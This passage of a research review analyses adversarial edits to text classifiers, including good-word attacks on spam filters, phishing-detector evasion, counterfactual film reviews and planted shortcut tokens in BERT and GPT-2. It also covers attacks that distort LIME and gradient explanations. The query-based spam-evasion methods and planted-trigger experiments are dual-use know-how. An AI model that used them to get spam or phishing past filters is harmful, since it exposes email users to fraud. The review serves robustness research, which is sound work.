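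Two papers had people check directly whether rewriting kept the meaning, but the rewriting was looser than word-level edits. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), four language-processing researchers compared claims with a language model's rewrites, and 81.8% of their 391 judgments were that the meaning had survived. One researcher saw a change in only 4.7% of cases and another in 32.7%, so the choice of raters can change such a figure considerably. In *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (2026), an expert found that the facts mostly survived when a language model changed the tone of news articles. Negative rewrites preserved the facts least well, usually because the model had altered a quotation.

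### What an edit to a deceptive text has to preserve

Readers can't perform the same check on a fake hotel review, because they can barely tell fakes from genuine reviews even before any edits. Editing a fake review also can't make it genuine, so a classifier that labels an edited fake as genuine is always wrong, even if the editor has replaced every word. Requiring the correct label to stay the same, which rules out bad edits for sentiment, therefore doesn't rule out any edits to fake reviews.

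The same problem arises whenever a text's label comes from its source. In the partisan news collection that Przybyła, Wu and colleagues used, journalists had rated whole websites, and each article got its label from its site. If an editor replaces every loaded word in a partisan article with a neutral one, a classifier may be right to label the edited article credible, even though this counts as an error under the dataset's label.

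It is harder to say whether a genuine review is still genuine after an edit. If a stranger changes "small bathroom" to "luxury bathroom" in a guest's review, the guest still stayed at the hotel, but the review now contains praise that the guest never gave. Many readers would no longer consider it genuine, even though it would keep that label in a dataset that records only who wrote the original.

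Researchers who study deception therefore need a rule about content. Readers can check Arora and colleagues' rule for hotel reviews by comparing the two versions, without knowing who wrote either. But an edit that passes this check can still remove evidence of a review's origin, as replacing "my husband and I" with "we" might. If the classifier then changes its label, the new label is wrong, but even a perfect reader who saw only the edited text might make the same mistake.

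## Linear and transformer models given the same edited texts

Giving the same edited texts to a linear model and a transformer can show which of them depends more on single words, provided the edits weren't tuned to either model. A program that tunes its edits to one classifier will make that classifier look weaker than any other. People who edit without seeing a classifier don't create this bias, and the clearest comparison so far comes from film reviews that people revised this way.

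### Good words for two spam filters

Even between two linear models, which one is more robust can depend on the edits. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how many words typical of legitimate email a spammer must add to get spam past a filter. The added words don't change the correct label, because the message is still spam.

Lowd and Meek trained two filters on the same Hotmail messages. The maximum-entropy filter, like any logistic regression, fits all its weights together. The naive Bayes filter sets each word's weight separately, as

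w = ln(P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)),

so a word ten times as common in legitimate email as in spam gets a weight of about −2.3. Both filters add up weights and compare the total with a threshold. Lowd and Meek set the thresholds so that each filter wrongly blocked 10% of legitimate email. They then rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold. Any set of added words whose weights total −1 therefore gets half of the blocked spam through.

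A spammer who gets no feedback from the filter has to guess which words will make a message look legitimate. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because spammers were already padding their emails with them. The most common English words helped, but the spammer needed between 845 and 2,110 of them. The best guesses were words much more frequent in ordinary English than in spam. The table shows how many of these words a spammer needed for each collection of English used to measure the frequencies.

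| Source of the word list | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters news | 112 | 735 |
| Written English | 133 | 305 |
| Spoken English | 159 | 256 |
| Usenet discussion groups | 257 | 149 |

The maximum-entropy filter was more than six times as hard to fool as the other filter with the news list, but easier to fool with the Usenet list, so a test using only one list would give a misleading comparison.

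A spammer who can send test messages does much better. The spammer starts with one spam message and one legitimate message, and changes the legitimate one into the spam message word by word until the filter blocks it. The last two versions differ by one word and lie on either side of the filter's threshold. The spammer then adds each dictionary word in turn to the version that the filter barely blocks. Any word that gets it through is a good word. A longer version of the method also compares good words with bad ones to find the strongest.

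| Attack | Naive Bayes: words | Naive Bayes: queries | Maximum entropy: words | Maximum entropy: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback, best list | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| First good words found | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Strongest good words | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

The two attacks with feedback are a fairer comparison, since the same procedure ran separately on each filter. The maximum-entropy filter was easier to fool both times, although it missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes in normal use. Its strongest good word had a weight of −0.63, compared with −0.13 for naive Bayes, so a single word could supply almost two thirds of the score change a typical spam message needed to get past the filter. If the weights had been published, the nine-word attack would have needed no test messages.

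Adding up to 100 words from a list of the strongest indicators of legitimate email got 99.9% of the blocked spam past the original maximum-entropy filter. When Lowd and Meek retrained the filter with edited spam in the training data, it again blocked about as much spam as it had before the attack. This defence relies on retraining the filter faster than spammers can find new words, which Lowd and Meek assumed but did not test.

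### Phishing emails in 2026

*Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection* (Ahmed and Pourmoafi, 2026) tested a linear model and a transformer on the same edited emails. The linear model was logistic regression on TF-IDF values for up to 20,000 single words and pairs of adjacent words, and the transformer was DistilBERT. The data came from six public collections totaling 82,255 emails, 51.9% of them phishing. Logistic regression trained on 65,804 of these, while DistilBERT trained on a sample of 50,000 because of hardware limits.

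The researchers tested both models on 16,451 held-out emails, 5,000 phishing emails written by a program, and 275 edited emails. The edited emails came from *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection Models* (Gholampour and Verma, 2023), which used TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and DeepWordBug. DeepWordBug misspells words, so not all of the edits are word-level.

| Test | Logistic regression | DistilBERT |
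|---|---|---|
| Held-out emails, accuracy | 98.6% | 99.0% |
| Program-written phishing, share detected | 85.0% | 89.0% |
| Edited emails, accuracy | 64.0% | 63.6% |
| Edited phishing, share detected | 87.1% | 90.8% |
| Edited legitimate emails, share recognised | 30.4% | 24.1% |

On the edited emails, one model classified only one more email correctly than the other. Ahmed and Pourmoafi conclude that neither is meaningfully more robust and that high accuracy on ordinary email doesn't predict robustness. They report only one combined result for the four attack programs, so their results don't show whether synonyms or misspellings did more harm to either model.

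The fall to 64% is also a poor measure of how much the edits help phishing get through. Of the 275 emails, 163 are phishing, so a program that labelled everything as phishing would score 59%. Logistic regression labelled 220 of the emails as phishing and DistilBERT labelled 233. Most of their errors were false alarms on legitimate emails, which phishers have no reason to edit. Of the 163 edited phishing emails, logistic regression missed 21 and DistilBERT missed 15.

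The edits may not have caused all the false alarms. Ahmed and Pourmoafi compare accuracy on the 275 edited emails with accuracy on different, unedited emails from their own six collections. They don't report accuracy on the 275 emails before editing. A model that has learned what legitimate email looks like in six collections may flag legitimate email from a seventh, for the same reason that classifiers trained on Chicago hotel reviews did badly on Yelp reviews.

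Logistic regression and DistilBERT often made the same mistakes. Both were right on 151 emails and both wrong on 75, while logistic regression alone was wrong on 24 and DistilBERT alone on 25. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on only about 36. The models gave the same label to 82.2% of the emails. Ahmed and Pourmoafi put agreement at 54.9%, but that is the share both models got right.

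Even so, the top words LIME and SHAP identified for the two models did not overlap. Logistic regression's list included "click", "account" and "http", whereas DistilBERT's importance scores were spread over names and ordinary words. Ahmed and Pourmoafi infer that different evidence led to similar weaknesses. That is possible, but they applied LIME and SHAP only to selected emails, and a shared tendency to label unfamiliar email as phishing would produce the same overlap in errors.

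### Why borrowed edits cannot rank two models

Gholampour and Verma's edited emails date from 2023, before Ahmed and Pourmoafi trained either model, so no program could have searched these two classifiers for weaknesses to guide the edits. This makes the near-tie hard to interpret.

Suppose models A and B are equally fragile, each fooled by one in ten possible edits to a given email, independently of the other. If a program tries edits on each email until one fools A, then A fails on every email in the resulting set, while B fails on about 10%. Searching against B instead would reverse the ranking. If the program searched against a third model, the ranking of A and B would depend on which of them shared more weaknesses with it.

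This bias can be very large. Edits TextFooler tuned to WordCNN hardly affected BERT, although TextFooler fooled BERT on most film reviews when it attacked BERT directly.

Chiper and Ionescu (2025) report in *Every Character Counts* that Gholampour and Verma's attacks fooled transformers including BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a smaller relative. If the 275 emails came from attacks on such models, they probably exploit weaknesses that DistilBERT, a relative of BERT, shares more than logistic regression does. DistilBERT would then be more robust than its tie with logistic regression suggests. But Chiper and Ionescu don't identify which model was attacked to produce these emails.

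Tang and Li (2025) did the reverse in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, choosing words to fool a linear SVM and adding them to spam that they gave to BERT and GPT-2. To find the words, they adjusted the TF-IDF values of spam emails until the SVM labelled the emails legitimate. They then kept the words whose values had changed most and which occurred only in legitimate email. This gave 11 words, including "kaminski" and "enrononline", for a collection built around the email of the company Enron, and 23, including "phonetic" and "workshop", for one that came mostly from a mailing list for linguists. Like "Chicago" in the hotel reviews, these words identify where the texts came from.

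The table gives the share of spam that BERT missed after two rounds of training.

| Position of the added words | Enron | Linguists' list |
|---|---|---|
| No words added | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| Before the email | 100% | 100% |
| After the first sentence | 34.5% | 44.9% |
| After the second sentence | 16.9% | 22.5% |
| After the third sentence | 13.1% | 12.2% |
| At the end | 2.8% | 4.1% |

Tang and Li limited both models to 32 word pieces per email. This limit is a simpler explanation for the effect of word position than theirs, which is that early words affect how the models process the rest of the email. The 23 linguistic words would probably fill the 32 pieces, so when those words came first, BERT may have received none of the spam text. Words at the end of a long email would fall outside the limit and have no effect. Tang and Li also don't report how often the SVM missed the same altered emails,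 so we can't tell from their results which kind of model the words hurt more.

Varying the position of added words is still useful, because a model that counts single words gives the same score wherever they appear. In *Evaluating Adversarial LLM Rewriting Attacks Against NLP-Based Phishing Detectors*, Liu and Stirewalt (2026) added harmless-looking words such as "meeting" and "report" to phishing emails, apparently to test DistilBERT. Placing the words before the email cut detection from 99.7% to 95.9%, while placing them after it cut detection only to 99.0%. They also trained a logistic regression but report no attack results for it.

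Edits chosen without a search can have no effect. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, misspelled words in a few spam text messages, inserted extra spaces, and ended them with a phrase such as "Thanks for your time". None of the messages got past DistilBERT. These edits were a weak test of DistilBERT's robustness, for the same reason that random dictionary words were a weak test of the Hotmail filters.

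A fairer way to rank the models would be to run the same search separately against each one, with the same limits on edits and queries. Lowd and Meek designed their attacks with feedback this way. Even then, the ranking holds only for that search method, because a method may suit one kind of model better than another.

### Film reviews revised to reverse their sentiment

Label-reversing edits avoid much of this difficulty because people can write them without consulting a classifier. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid Mechanical Turk workers 65 cents per review to turn positive film reviews negative and vice versa. The workers spent about five minutes on each review and had to keep it coherent and make no unnecessary changes.

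One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" to "one of the wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Others made edits that are harder to detect from word counts. One changed "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic" in a description of the world of Atlantis, and another put quotation marks around "deep" and "realistic" to make the praise sarcastic. Some workers inserted whole phrases, so the revisions are not strictly word-level edits.

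Two workers revised each of 2,500 reviews, and they often disagreed about what to change. Kaushik and colleagues divided the number of positions both workers had edited by the number that at least one had edited. This overlap averaged 25.5%, falling from 41.6% for the shortest reviews to 16.2% for the longest, evidently because a long review offers many ways to reverse its sentiment.

The researchers rejected about 2% of the revisions, mostly because the sentiment was unchanged. They accepted neither revision for 60 originals, and kept one accepted revision, chosen at random, for each of the remaining 2,440. The final dataset has the same total, with 1,707 reviews for training, 245 for tuning and 488 for testing. Each of the 488 original test reviews therefore appears to be paired with one revision that has the opposite correct label.

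### How many pairs each model gets right

A classifier that accounts for the edit should label both versions of a review correctly. Kaushik and colleagues report accuracy on the originals and on the revisions, but not the share of pairs in which both versions are labeled correctly. The two accuracies still limit what that share can be.

Let a be the share of originals a model gets right, r the share of revisions, and p the share of pairs in which it gets both right. Since p can't exceed either accuracy, it is at most the smaller of a and r. The share of pairs with at least one correct answer is a + r − p, which can't exceed 1. Therefore

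a + r − 1 ≤ p ≤ min(a, r).

The table applies this to five models trained on the 1,707 original reviews. The SVM and naive Bayes models are linear and use TF-IDF values. The Bi-LSTM starts with random numbers for every word. The ELMo model is a similar network, but it uses word representations from a network already trained on a large amount of other text.

| Model | Originals | Revisions | Both versions right |
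|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 74.9% | 47.3% | 22% to 47% |
| SVM | 80.0% | 51.0% | 31% to 51% |
| Bi-LSTM | 79.3% | 55.7% | 35% to 56% |
| ELMo | 81.9% | 66.7% | 49% to 67% |
| BERT | 87.4% | 82.2% | 70% to 82% |

BERT's range is entirely above the others, so BERT must have got more pairs right than any other model. The ranges for the SVM and the Bi-LSTM overlap, so it is uncertain which of the two got more pairs right.

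The true values are probably near the lower ends of these ranges. The share of pairs with both answers right, p, exceeds the share with both wrong by exactly a + r − 1, which is 31 points for the SVM. To get both wrong, the SVM must misclassify the original and then switch to the opposite label, which is also wrong, after a worker reverses the sentiment. If that is rare, p is only a little above 31%.

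Kaushik and colleagues compare the SVM's 51.0% on revisions with random guessing, but a more informative baseline is a model that keeps its original label for every revised review. If the SVM had done that, it would have been right only on revisions of reviews it had originally misclassified, for an accuracy of 20.0%. It therefore responded to many of the workers' edits, but other words in the reviews often outweighed them.

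### Romance, horror and other irrelevant words

Some of those other words have nothing to do with the writer's opinion. Kaushik and colleagues found that the linear models' strongest features for positive sentiment included "romantic", "will", "my", "has", "life" and "both". Those for negative sentiment included "horror", "own", "jesus", "cannot", "minutes", "script" and "something".

Words that don't express sentiment can keep a linear model from changing its label after a small edit. Suppose a negative review of a horror film contains "worst" (−1.2), "horror" (−0.6), "script" (−0.4) and "minutes" (−0.3), for a score of −2.5. A worker makes the review positive by changing "worst" to "best", which has a weight of 1.0. The other three words still contribute −1.3, so the score rises only to −0.3 and the model still labels the review negative.

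To measure how well the unedited words predict sentiment, Kaushik and colleagues trained the models on reviews with every edited passage deleted, then tested them on intact originals. The SVM was right 57.8% of the time, naive Bayes 59.1% and the Bi-LSTM 60.2%. ELMo got 50.3% and BERT 49.2%, which is no better than guessing. BERT apparently learned little from words that had nothing to do with sentiment, at least with this few training reviews.

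Training on the revisions changed the results for the linear model dramatically.

| Training reviews | SVM, originals | SVM, revisions | BERT, originals | BERT, revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 originals | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,707 revisions | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| Both of these | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
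| 19,000 originals | 87.8% | 60.9% | 93.2% | 88.3% |
| 19,000 originals and the revisions | 87.8% | 76.2% | 93.2% | 93.9% |

The SVM trained on both versions must have got between 71% and 84% of the pairs right, about the same as BERT trained on originals alone. A bag-of-words model can therefore respond correctly to most of these revisions. The SVM trained on originals failed mainly because of the weights it had learned, although a model that counts words cannot interpret the sarcastic quotation marks.

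Adding more original reviews helped much less. The SVM trained on 19,000 originals classified only 60.9% of the revised reviews correctly, compared with 82.2% for BERT trained on 1,707. Someone reading the larger model's cue words would presumably still find irrelevant ones to exploit.

### Pretraining or architecture

At least two differences could explain BERT's advantage over the linear models. BERT uses word order and context, and it was pretrained on billions of words before it was trained on labelled reviews. The Bi-LSTM also uses word order and context but had no such pretraining. It scored 55.7% on the revisions, just under five points above the SVM, so being able to use word order made little difference with so few training reviews.

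ELMo, which is pretrained but has no transformer layers, scored 66.7%. This score and the failure of both pretrained models to learn from the leftover words suggest that pretraining matters. Kaushik and colleagues likewise suggest that BERT may have benefited from exposure to a larger body of text in which the misleading patterns did not hold.

ELMo's advantage over the Bi-LSTM on revisions shrank with more training data. The Bi-LSTM rose from 55.7% to 59.6% with 3,400 originals and 68.0% with 19,000, while ELMo went from 66.7% to 61.1% and then 64.3%. The Bi-LSTM's final lead is about 18 of the 488 reviews and could be chance. Perhaps pretraining mostly makes up for a shortage of labelled reviews, but that can't fully explain BERT's results, since it was still 20 points ahead of the Bi-LSTM with 19,000 originals.

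BERT also differs from ELMo in its size, its pretraining and how it adapts to the task. The experiment's results support pretraining as an explanation better than they support sensitivity to word order. But the experiment did not include a transformer trained from scratch on the reviews, which would be needed to separate the effect of pretraining from that of the transformer design.

### Contrast sets and competency problems

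In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Matt Gardner and colleagues (2020) proposed routinely testing models on small manual edits. A contrast set is a test example together with slightly altered versions of it, most of which have a different correct answer. Experts, often the people who built the dataset, write the alterations. Gardner and colleagues also proposed counting a set as correct only if the model answers every version correctly. For a set with one original and one revision, this measure is paired accuracy, for which Kaushik and colleagues' figures give only bounds.

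In *Competency Problems* (2021), Gardner and another group of colleagues gave a theoretical reason for such edits. They call a task a competency problem if no single feature, taken alone, should carry any information about the label. With two equally common labels, this means that

P(positive | the text contains word w) = 0.5

for every word w. The argument is that context can always reverse a word's contribution. "Amazing" can appear in "not amazing" or "it could have been amazing", so someone who understands the language would not decide from that word alone. If "amazing" predicts the label in a dataset, the correlation comes from how people happened to write or select the texts.

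A standard statistical test can find such words. If a word occurs in n texts and a share q of them are positive, then

z = (q − 0.5) / √(0.25 / n)

measures how far q is from one half, in standard errors. Suppose that "horror" occurs in 100 reviews, of which 30 are positive. Then z is −4, too large a deviation to put down to chance. Because n is in the formula, a slight imbalance also becomes detectable in a large enough dataset. With 10,000 reviews, a word that is positive 52% of the time has a z of 4. Collecting more data in the same way therefore gives a model more of these correlations to learn.

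Paired revisions remove these correlations. If workers reverse the sentiment of all 100 reviews containing "horror" and leave the word in place, the combined data have 200 reviews with the word, 100 of them positive, and z is zero. When Kaushik and colleagues trained linear models on both versions, the irrelevant words stopped predicting sentiment. They explain that workers never edited those words because the words had nothing to do with sentiment. But "even", which is on their list of irrelevant words, is also among the ten words that workers most often removed from negative reviews, perhaps because of phrases such as "not even funny".

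Under the theory of competency problems, more words count as irrelevant than most people would expect. Both "amazing" and "horror" do, because context can override either, whereas Kaushik and colleagues object only to words like "horror". Relying on "amazing" is reasonable when sorting ordinary reviews, because most people who write it mean it. The stricter standard makes more sense if attacks are a concern, since an attacker can choose contexts in which the word misleads.

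### Doubts about training on revised reviews

Kaushik and colleagues also tested their models on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and Twitter posts. Training on both versions of the film reviews, rather than on the same number of originals, improved accuracy in 14 of 15 comparisons. In the other, ELMo's accuracy on Amazon reviews fell by 0.7 points. On the same Amazon reviews, the Bi-LSTM's accuracy rose from 65.9% to 82.7% and BERT's from 80.0% to 85.1%.

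Later researchers were less convinced that minimal revisions are the best way to get such gains. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, cite three earlier critical studies and argue that minimal revisions are often unnatural and too much alike. One of their examples praises a film for its "loose collection of intelligible analogies", a phrase unlikely to appear in a real positive review. To get freer revisions, they extracted the main concepts from a sentence, such as "movie" and "plot devices", and had a GPT-2 model trained on text of the opposite sentiment write a new sentence containing them.

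They then trained RoBERTa on single sentences from the film reviews, together with either the workers' revisions or the freer ones. The freer revisions gave better results on most tests outside film reviews, but the workers' revisions were still better for classifying other revisions written by people. Howard and colleagues suggest that this advantage may come from the similarity between the training and test revisions.

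Kaushik and colleagues' own results support that suspicion. BERT distinguished originals from revisions 77.3% of the time, so the workers had left recognisable traces. The SVM trained only on revisions scored 91.2% on new revisions, higher than it ever scored on originals, even when trained on 19,000 of them. The workers probably relied on a small set of obvious words. When they made reviews positive, the words they inserted most often included "great", "good", "best" and "amazing".

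*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2022) identifies a related risk: a model may learn to rely on the words that editors usually change and neglect other valid evidence. This can happen because revisions weaken the correlation between the label and every word the editors leave alone, including words that do express sentiment. The risk is plausible because when two of Kaushik and colleagues' workers reversed the sentiment of the same review, they mostly changed different parts of it, so any single revision leaves much of the relevant wording untouched.

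## Tests of whether explanations point to the words a model uses

An editor who deletes the word that an explanation scores highest assumes that the classifier relied on it. But different explanation methods often give the highest score to different words. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2022) shows how four common methods scored the words in one sentence about a film, all for the same BERT classifier. The name "eastwood" has the highest score under one method, the lowest under two others, including LIME, and a middling score under integrated gradients.

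One test of an explanation method deletes the words it ranks highest and measures how far the classifier's confidence falls. This test favours methods that resemble it, because deletion is itself a way of scoring words. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared three methods on a BERT sentiment classifier, and the best method changed with the test. The method that scores words by deleting them won when the test deleted words, the one that swaps in likely alternatives won when the test replaced words, and the one that blanks words out with padding won when the test used padding. A fairer test needs a classifier whose most important word the experimenter already knows.

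### Planting the answer

Bastings and colleagues built such classifiers by adding an artificial rule to the training data. They copied some of the texts, inserted one of two made-up tokens at a random position in each copy, and labeled the copy "positive" or "negative" according to the token, regardless of what the text said. The copies made the training data 20% larger, so about one text in six followed the rule. Neither token occurred in the original texts, so none of those texts contradicted the rule.

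Two checks then confirmed that the token mattered. On a test set where the token decided every label, a model trained on the mixed data had to label nearly all the texts correctly. A model trained only on the original texts had to score 50% on the same test set, which ruled out other words revealing the labels. BERT averaged 99.9% after training on the mixed data, and lost at most 0.6 points on ordinary texts.

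The explanation method's score is the share of test texts in which it ranks the planted token first. Bastings and colleagues also planted rules that need two tokens, because real patterns often span several words. For example, BERT models trained on film reviews learn to rely on ratings such as "3 out of 10", in which the "3" alone means little. One planted rule lets a token decide the label only if a second token is also present, and the other uses the order of two tokens to decide it. For these rules, the score is the share of the two planted tokens that the method ranks in the top two.

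The tests covered BERT and a BiLSTM ("LSTM" in the table) on single sentences about films, whole film reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. The table gives the scores for whole film reviews. "Gradient size" measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in the numbers that represent a word, ignoring the direction of the response. "Gradient × input" multiplies the gradient by those numbers.

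| Method | LSTM: one token | LSTM: token in context | LSTM: ordered pair | BERT: one token | BERT: token in context | BERT: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| LIME, 3,000 variants | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

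The best method depends on the model. Gradient size scored at least 0.87 on BERT in all nine combinations of texts and rules, but on the LSTM it found the single token in only 37% of the toxicity texts. Gradient × input found the single token every time on the LSTM, but in only 29% of the film sentences on BERT. A method that finds a single token may not find both tokens of a two-token rule, and a score near 0.5 on such a rule can mean that the method reliably finds one token and misses the other. On the LSTM's toxicity texts, a reader had to go an average of 26 words down the gradient-size ranking to find both tokens of the context rule.

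Small changes in a method's settings affect the results almost as much as the choice of method. Averaging the gradient over the numbers in a word's embedding, instead of taking its magnitude, cut the scores on BERT to between 0.34 and 0.46. Integrated gradients found the single token in 29% of film sentences with the all-zero baseline that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend, and in 71% with a baseline made of BERT's mask token. LIME scored 0.44 on BERT's ordered pairs in film reviews when it used 100 variants of each text, and 0.70 when it used 1,000.

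These results come from one training run per model. They also come from an easy case, since the planted token determines the label alone or with one other token, whereas "husband" in a hotel review is one weak clue among many.

### A planted name that the model only partly relies on

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) ran a more natural test using actors' names. They replaced the names in about 0.3% of the short film-review excerpts in their training set, so that one actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. They then trained GPT-2 to classify the excerpts.

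Even this small amount made it possible to fool the model by swapping names. When the researchers replaced the original actor in positive reviews with the "negative" one, accuracy on those reviews fell from 84.1% to 54.3%. The opposite swap in negative reviews cut accuracy from 69.9% to 33.4%. With names in 1% of the training texts, the model misclassified every review that contained the wrong actor. Changing the actor's name doesn't change the reviewer's opinion, so these edits preserve the label.

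Eshuijs and colleagues then measured how well explanation scores separated the planted name from randomly chosen names. LIME and their new method did about equally well, and both beat integrated gradients. The new method looks for attention heads (the separate units that carry out attention within a layer) whose output favours one label, and traces that output back to particular words. It produced a wider gap in scores between planted and ordinary names than LIME, and needed one pass through the model where LIME needed 3,000. Switching off the heads it identified reduced the average damage from misleading names from 30 points to 6, which is good evidence that those heads produced much of the effect.

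But this test measures only whether one name scores higher than another. An attacker who doesn't already suspect actors' names has to pick the right word out of the whole review.

### Features nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied that harder problem in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, but only with images (X-rays of hands and knees, and photographs of dogs). They trained some models to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and trained others that ignored these features.

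When an image contained the tag, the explanations usually highlighted it, whether or not the model relied on it. The researchers compared each explanation with an ideal one that marked only the tag, on a similarity scale where unrelated images score close to 0 and identical ones score 1. Average similarity ranged from 0.47 to 0.88 for models that relied on the tag and from 0.41 to 0.81 for models that did not. Explanations of images without the tag gave no clear sign that anything was wrong with the model.

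Two hundred people rated, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. None of the three kinds of explanation led people to reject the faulty classifiers conclusively unless they had heard about possible spurious features, and even then only one kind did. That kind tests the model's response to a concept that the user names in advance. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this pessimism. It proposes another way to compare explanation methods and argues that some may reveal unknown spurious features.

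Part of the problem clearly carries over to text, since local explanations cannot reveal that a model relies on "Chicago" if none of the reviews they explain mentions the city. The false alarms may carry over too, but the planted-word scores cannot show this because Bastings and colleagues computed them only for models that did rely on the token. Style is a rough counterpart to a blurred background, because it can be spread over a whole text with no single word to highlight.

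### Changing the explanation while the label stays

In a stability test, a program replaces words to change the explanation while keeping the classifier's label the same, whereas the usual attack tries to change the label. If a few synonyms reorder the list of important words, a reader has reason to doubt the list.

*Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2022) presents a program called TextExplanationFooler. It masks each word in turn to measure how much the explanation changes, then works through the words from most to least influential. For each word, it tries up to 15 replacements, chosen from the word's near neighbours in the kind of word vectors that TextFooler uses. Of the replacements that leave the label unchanged, it keeps the one that gives word scores least correlated with the original scores.

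One review praised a horror film's "excitement" and "power". The program replaced these words with the synonyms "arousal" and "wattage", and the correlation between the integrated gradients scores before and after the change fell to 0.18, where 1 would mean no change in the pattern. The researchers tested the program on six models, including BERT and RoBERTa, using film reviews, business reviews and news, some of it fake. On every dataset, the program lowered the correlation much further than random synonyms did. No model was clearly more stable than the others when the explanation came from gradients.

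The program's edits also worked, though less well, on models and explanation methods it had not searched against. Ivankay and colleagues compiled fixed lists of replacements that lowered the correlation without any queries to the target. For film reviews, the list included "decent" for "good", "whopping" for "great" and "wicked" for "bad".

Such replacements make the results hard to interpret. In most reviews, a reader would not read "whopping" as a synonym for "great", and raters rejected most of the substitutions that TextFooler drew from similar vectors. The program may also replace the words that the explanation ranked highest, and an explanation should change when its top word is removed.

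### LIME's own noise

LIME's explanations vary even when nobody edits the text, because LIME deletes words at random. Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, measured this variation before running any attacks. They explained the same texts using between 1,000 and 7,000 random variants of each, and compared the word lists with those from the default 5,000. Their similarity measure gives most weight to the top of the list. The lists were on average 84% similar for descriptions of medical symptoms, which averaged 29 words, but only 71.5% similar for film reviews, which averaged 230. Most of the disagreement came from the runs with fewer variants.

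Their program, XAIFooler, then searches for edits that change LIME's list further. It must keep the model's predicted label, replace no more than about a tenth of the words, and leave the top-ranked words unchanged. In one description of symptoms, changing "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently" moved "joint" (in "joint pain") from third place on the list to eleventh without changing the predicted disease.

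The table shows how many of LIME's top five words for a film review were still in the top five afterwards.

| Change to the review | BERT | DistilBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, LIME's own noise | 83% | 83% | 82% |
| Random replacements | 80% | 84% | 78% |
| XAIFooler's replacements | 72% | 75% | 72% |

For BERT, LIME's noise alone displaced an average of 0.85 words out of five, and XAIFooler's edits displaced 1.4. About 60% of the apparent effect would have occurred without any edit. Some of the rest may also be noise, because XAIFooler keeps whichever edit changes the list most, and random variation in a LIME run can make a harmless edit look effective. The measured change also depends on the method used to compare the lists, which is the subject of a follow-up, *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (2025).

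Newer versions of LIME are designed to produce better variants. *LIME-LLM* (2026) uses a language model to write fluent variants of the text in place of LIME's broken sentences. The paper reports scores 34% to 135% higher than LIME's on a standard measure of how well a method separates important words from unimportant ones.

### When the model's reasoning has changed too

Ju and colleagues raise a strong objection to stability tests. A model can give two reviews the same label for different reasons, especially when there are only two labels. If the edits made the model rely on different words, a correct explanation has to change.

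Researchers showed that an edit can change which words a model uses without changing the label it predicts. They used a model in which one part selects 20% of the words in a sentence and a second part predicts the sentiment from those words alone. It was 85.6% accurate on sentences about films. The researchers adapted TextFooler to search for edits that kept the label but changed the selection. Replacing a tenth of the words was enough, in 31.8% of the sentences, to make the model select none of the words it had originally selected, or their synonyms. Replacing a fifth was enough in 50.5%. An explanation that changes after such an edit can therefore be accurate. It is less clear how often this is true for BERT, which doesn't make an all-or-nothing choice of words and may shift more gradually.

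Tang, Chen and Ji (2022), in *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy*, tried to determine whether unstable explanations come from the model or the explanation method. They tested ordinary classifiers, including BERT, by adding random noise either to the numbers that represent the words or to the probabilities the classifier returned. Noise in the word representations considerably changed the explanations from LIME and two related methods. Noise in the probabilities barely changed them, even when it reduced accuracy about as much. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model is the more likely source of the instability.

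Neither argument accounts for the noise that Burger and colleagues measured. When the model and the review stay the same, the model's reasons cannot have changed, so any difference in the list of words must come from LIME. Tang and colleagues disturbed the probabilities but did not test the effect of LIME's choice of words to delete.

Even when an explanation correctly changes after the first edit to a review, the change is a problem for an attacker, because the words that mattered in the original may no longer matter. Words that matter to a copy of the classifier may also not matter to the classifier itself. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) compares explanations across models that differ only in the random elements of their training. When a single word decided the class of ten-word sentences, the explanations were almost identical. Shuffling the words in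 the sentences made the explanations slightly less similar, although every model still classified perfectly.

### What an accurate ranking is worth to an attacker

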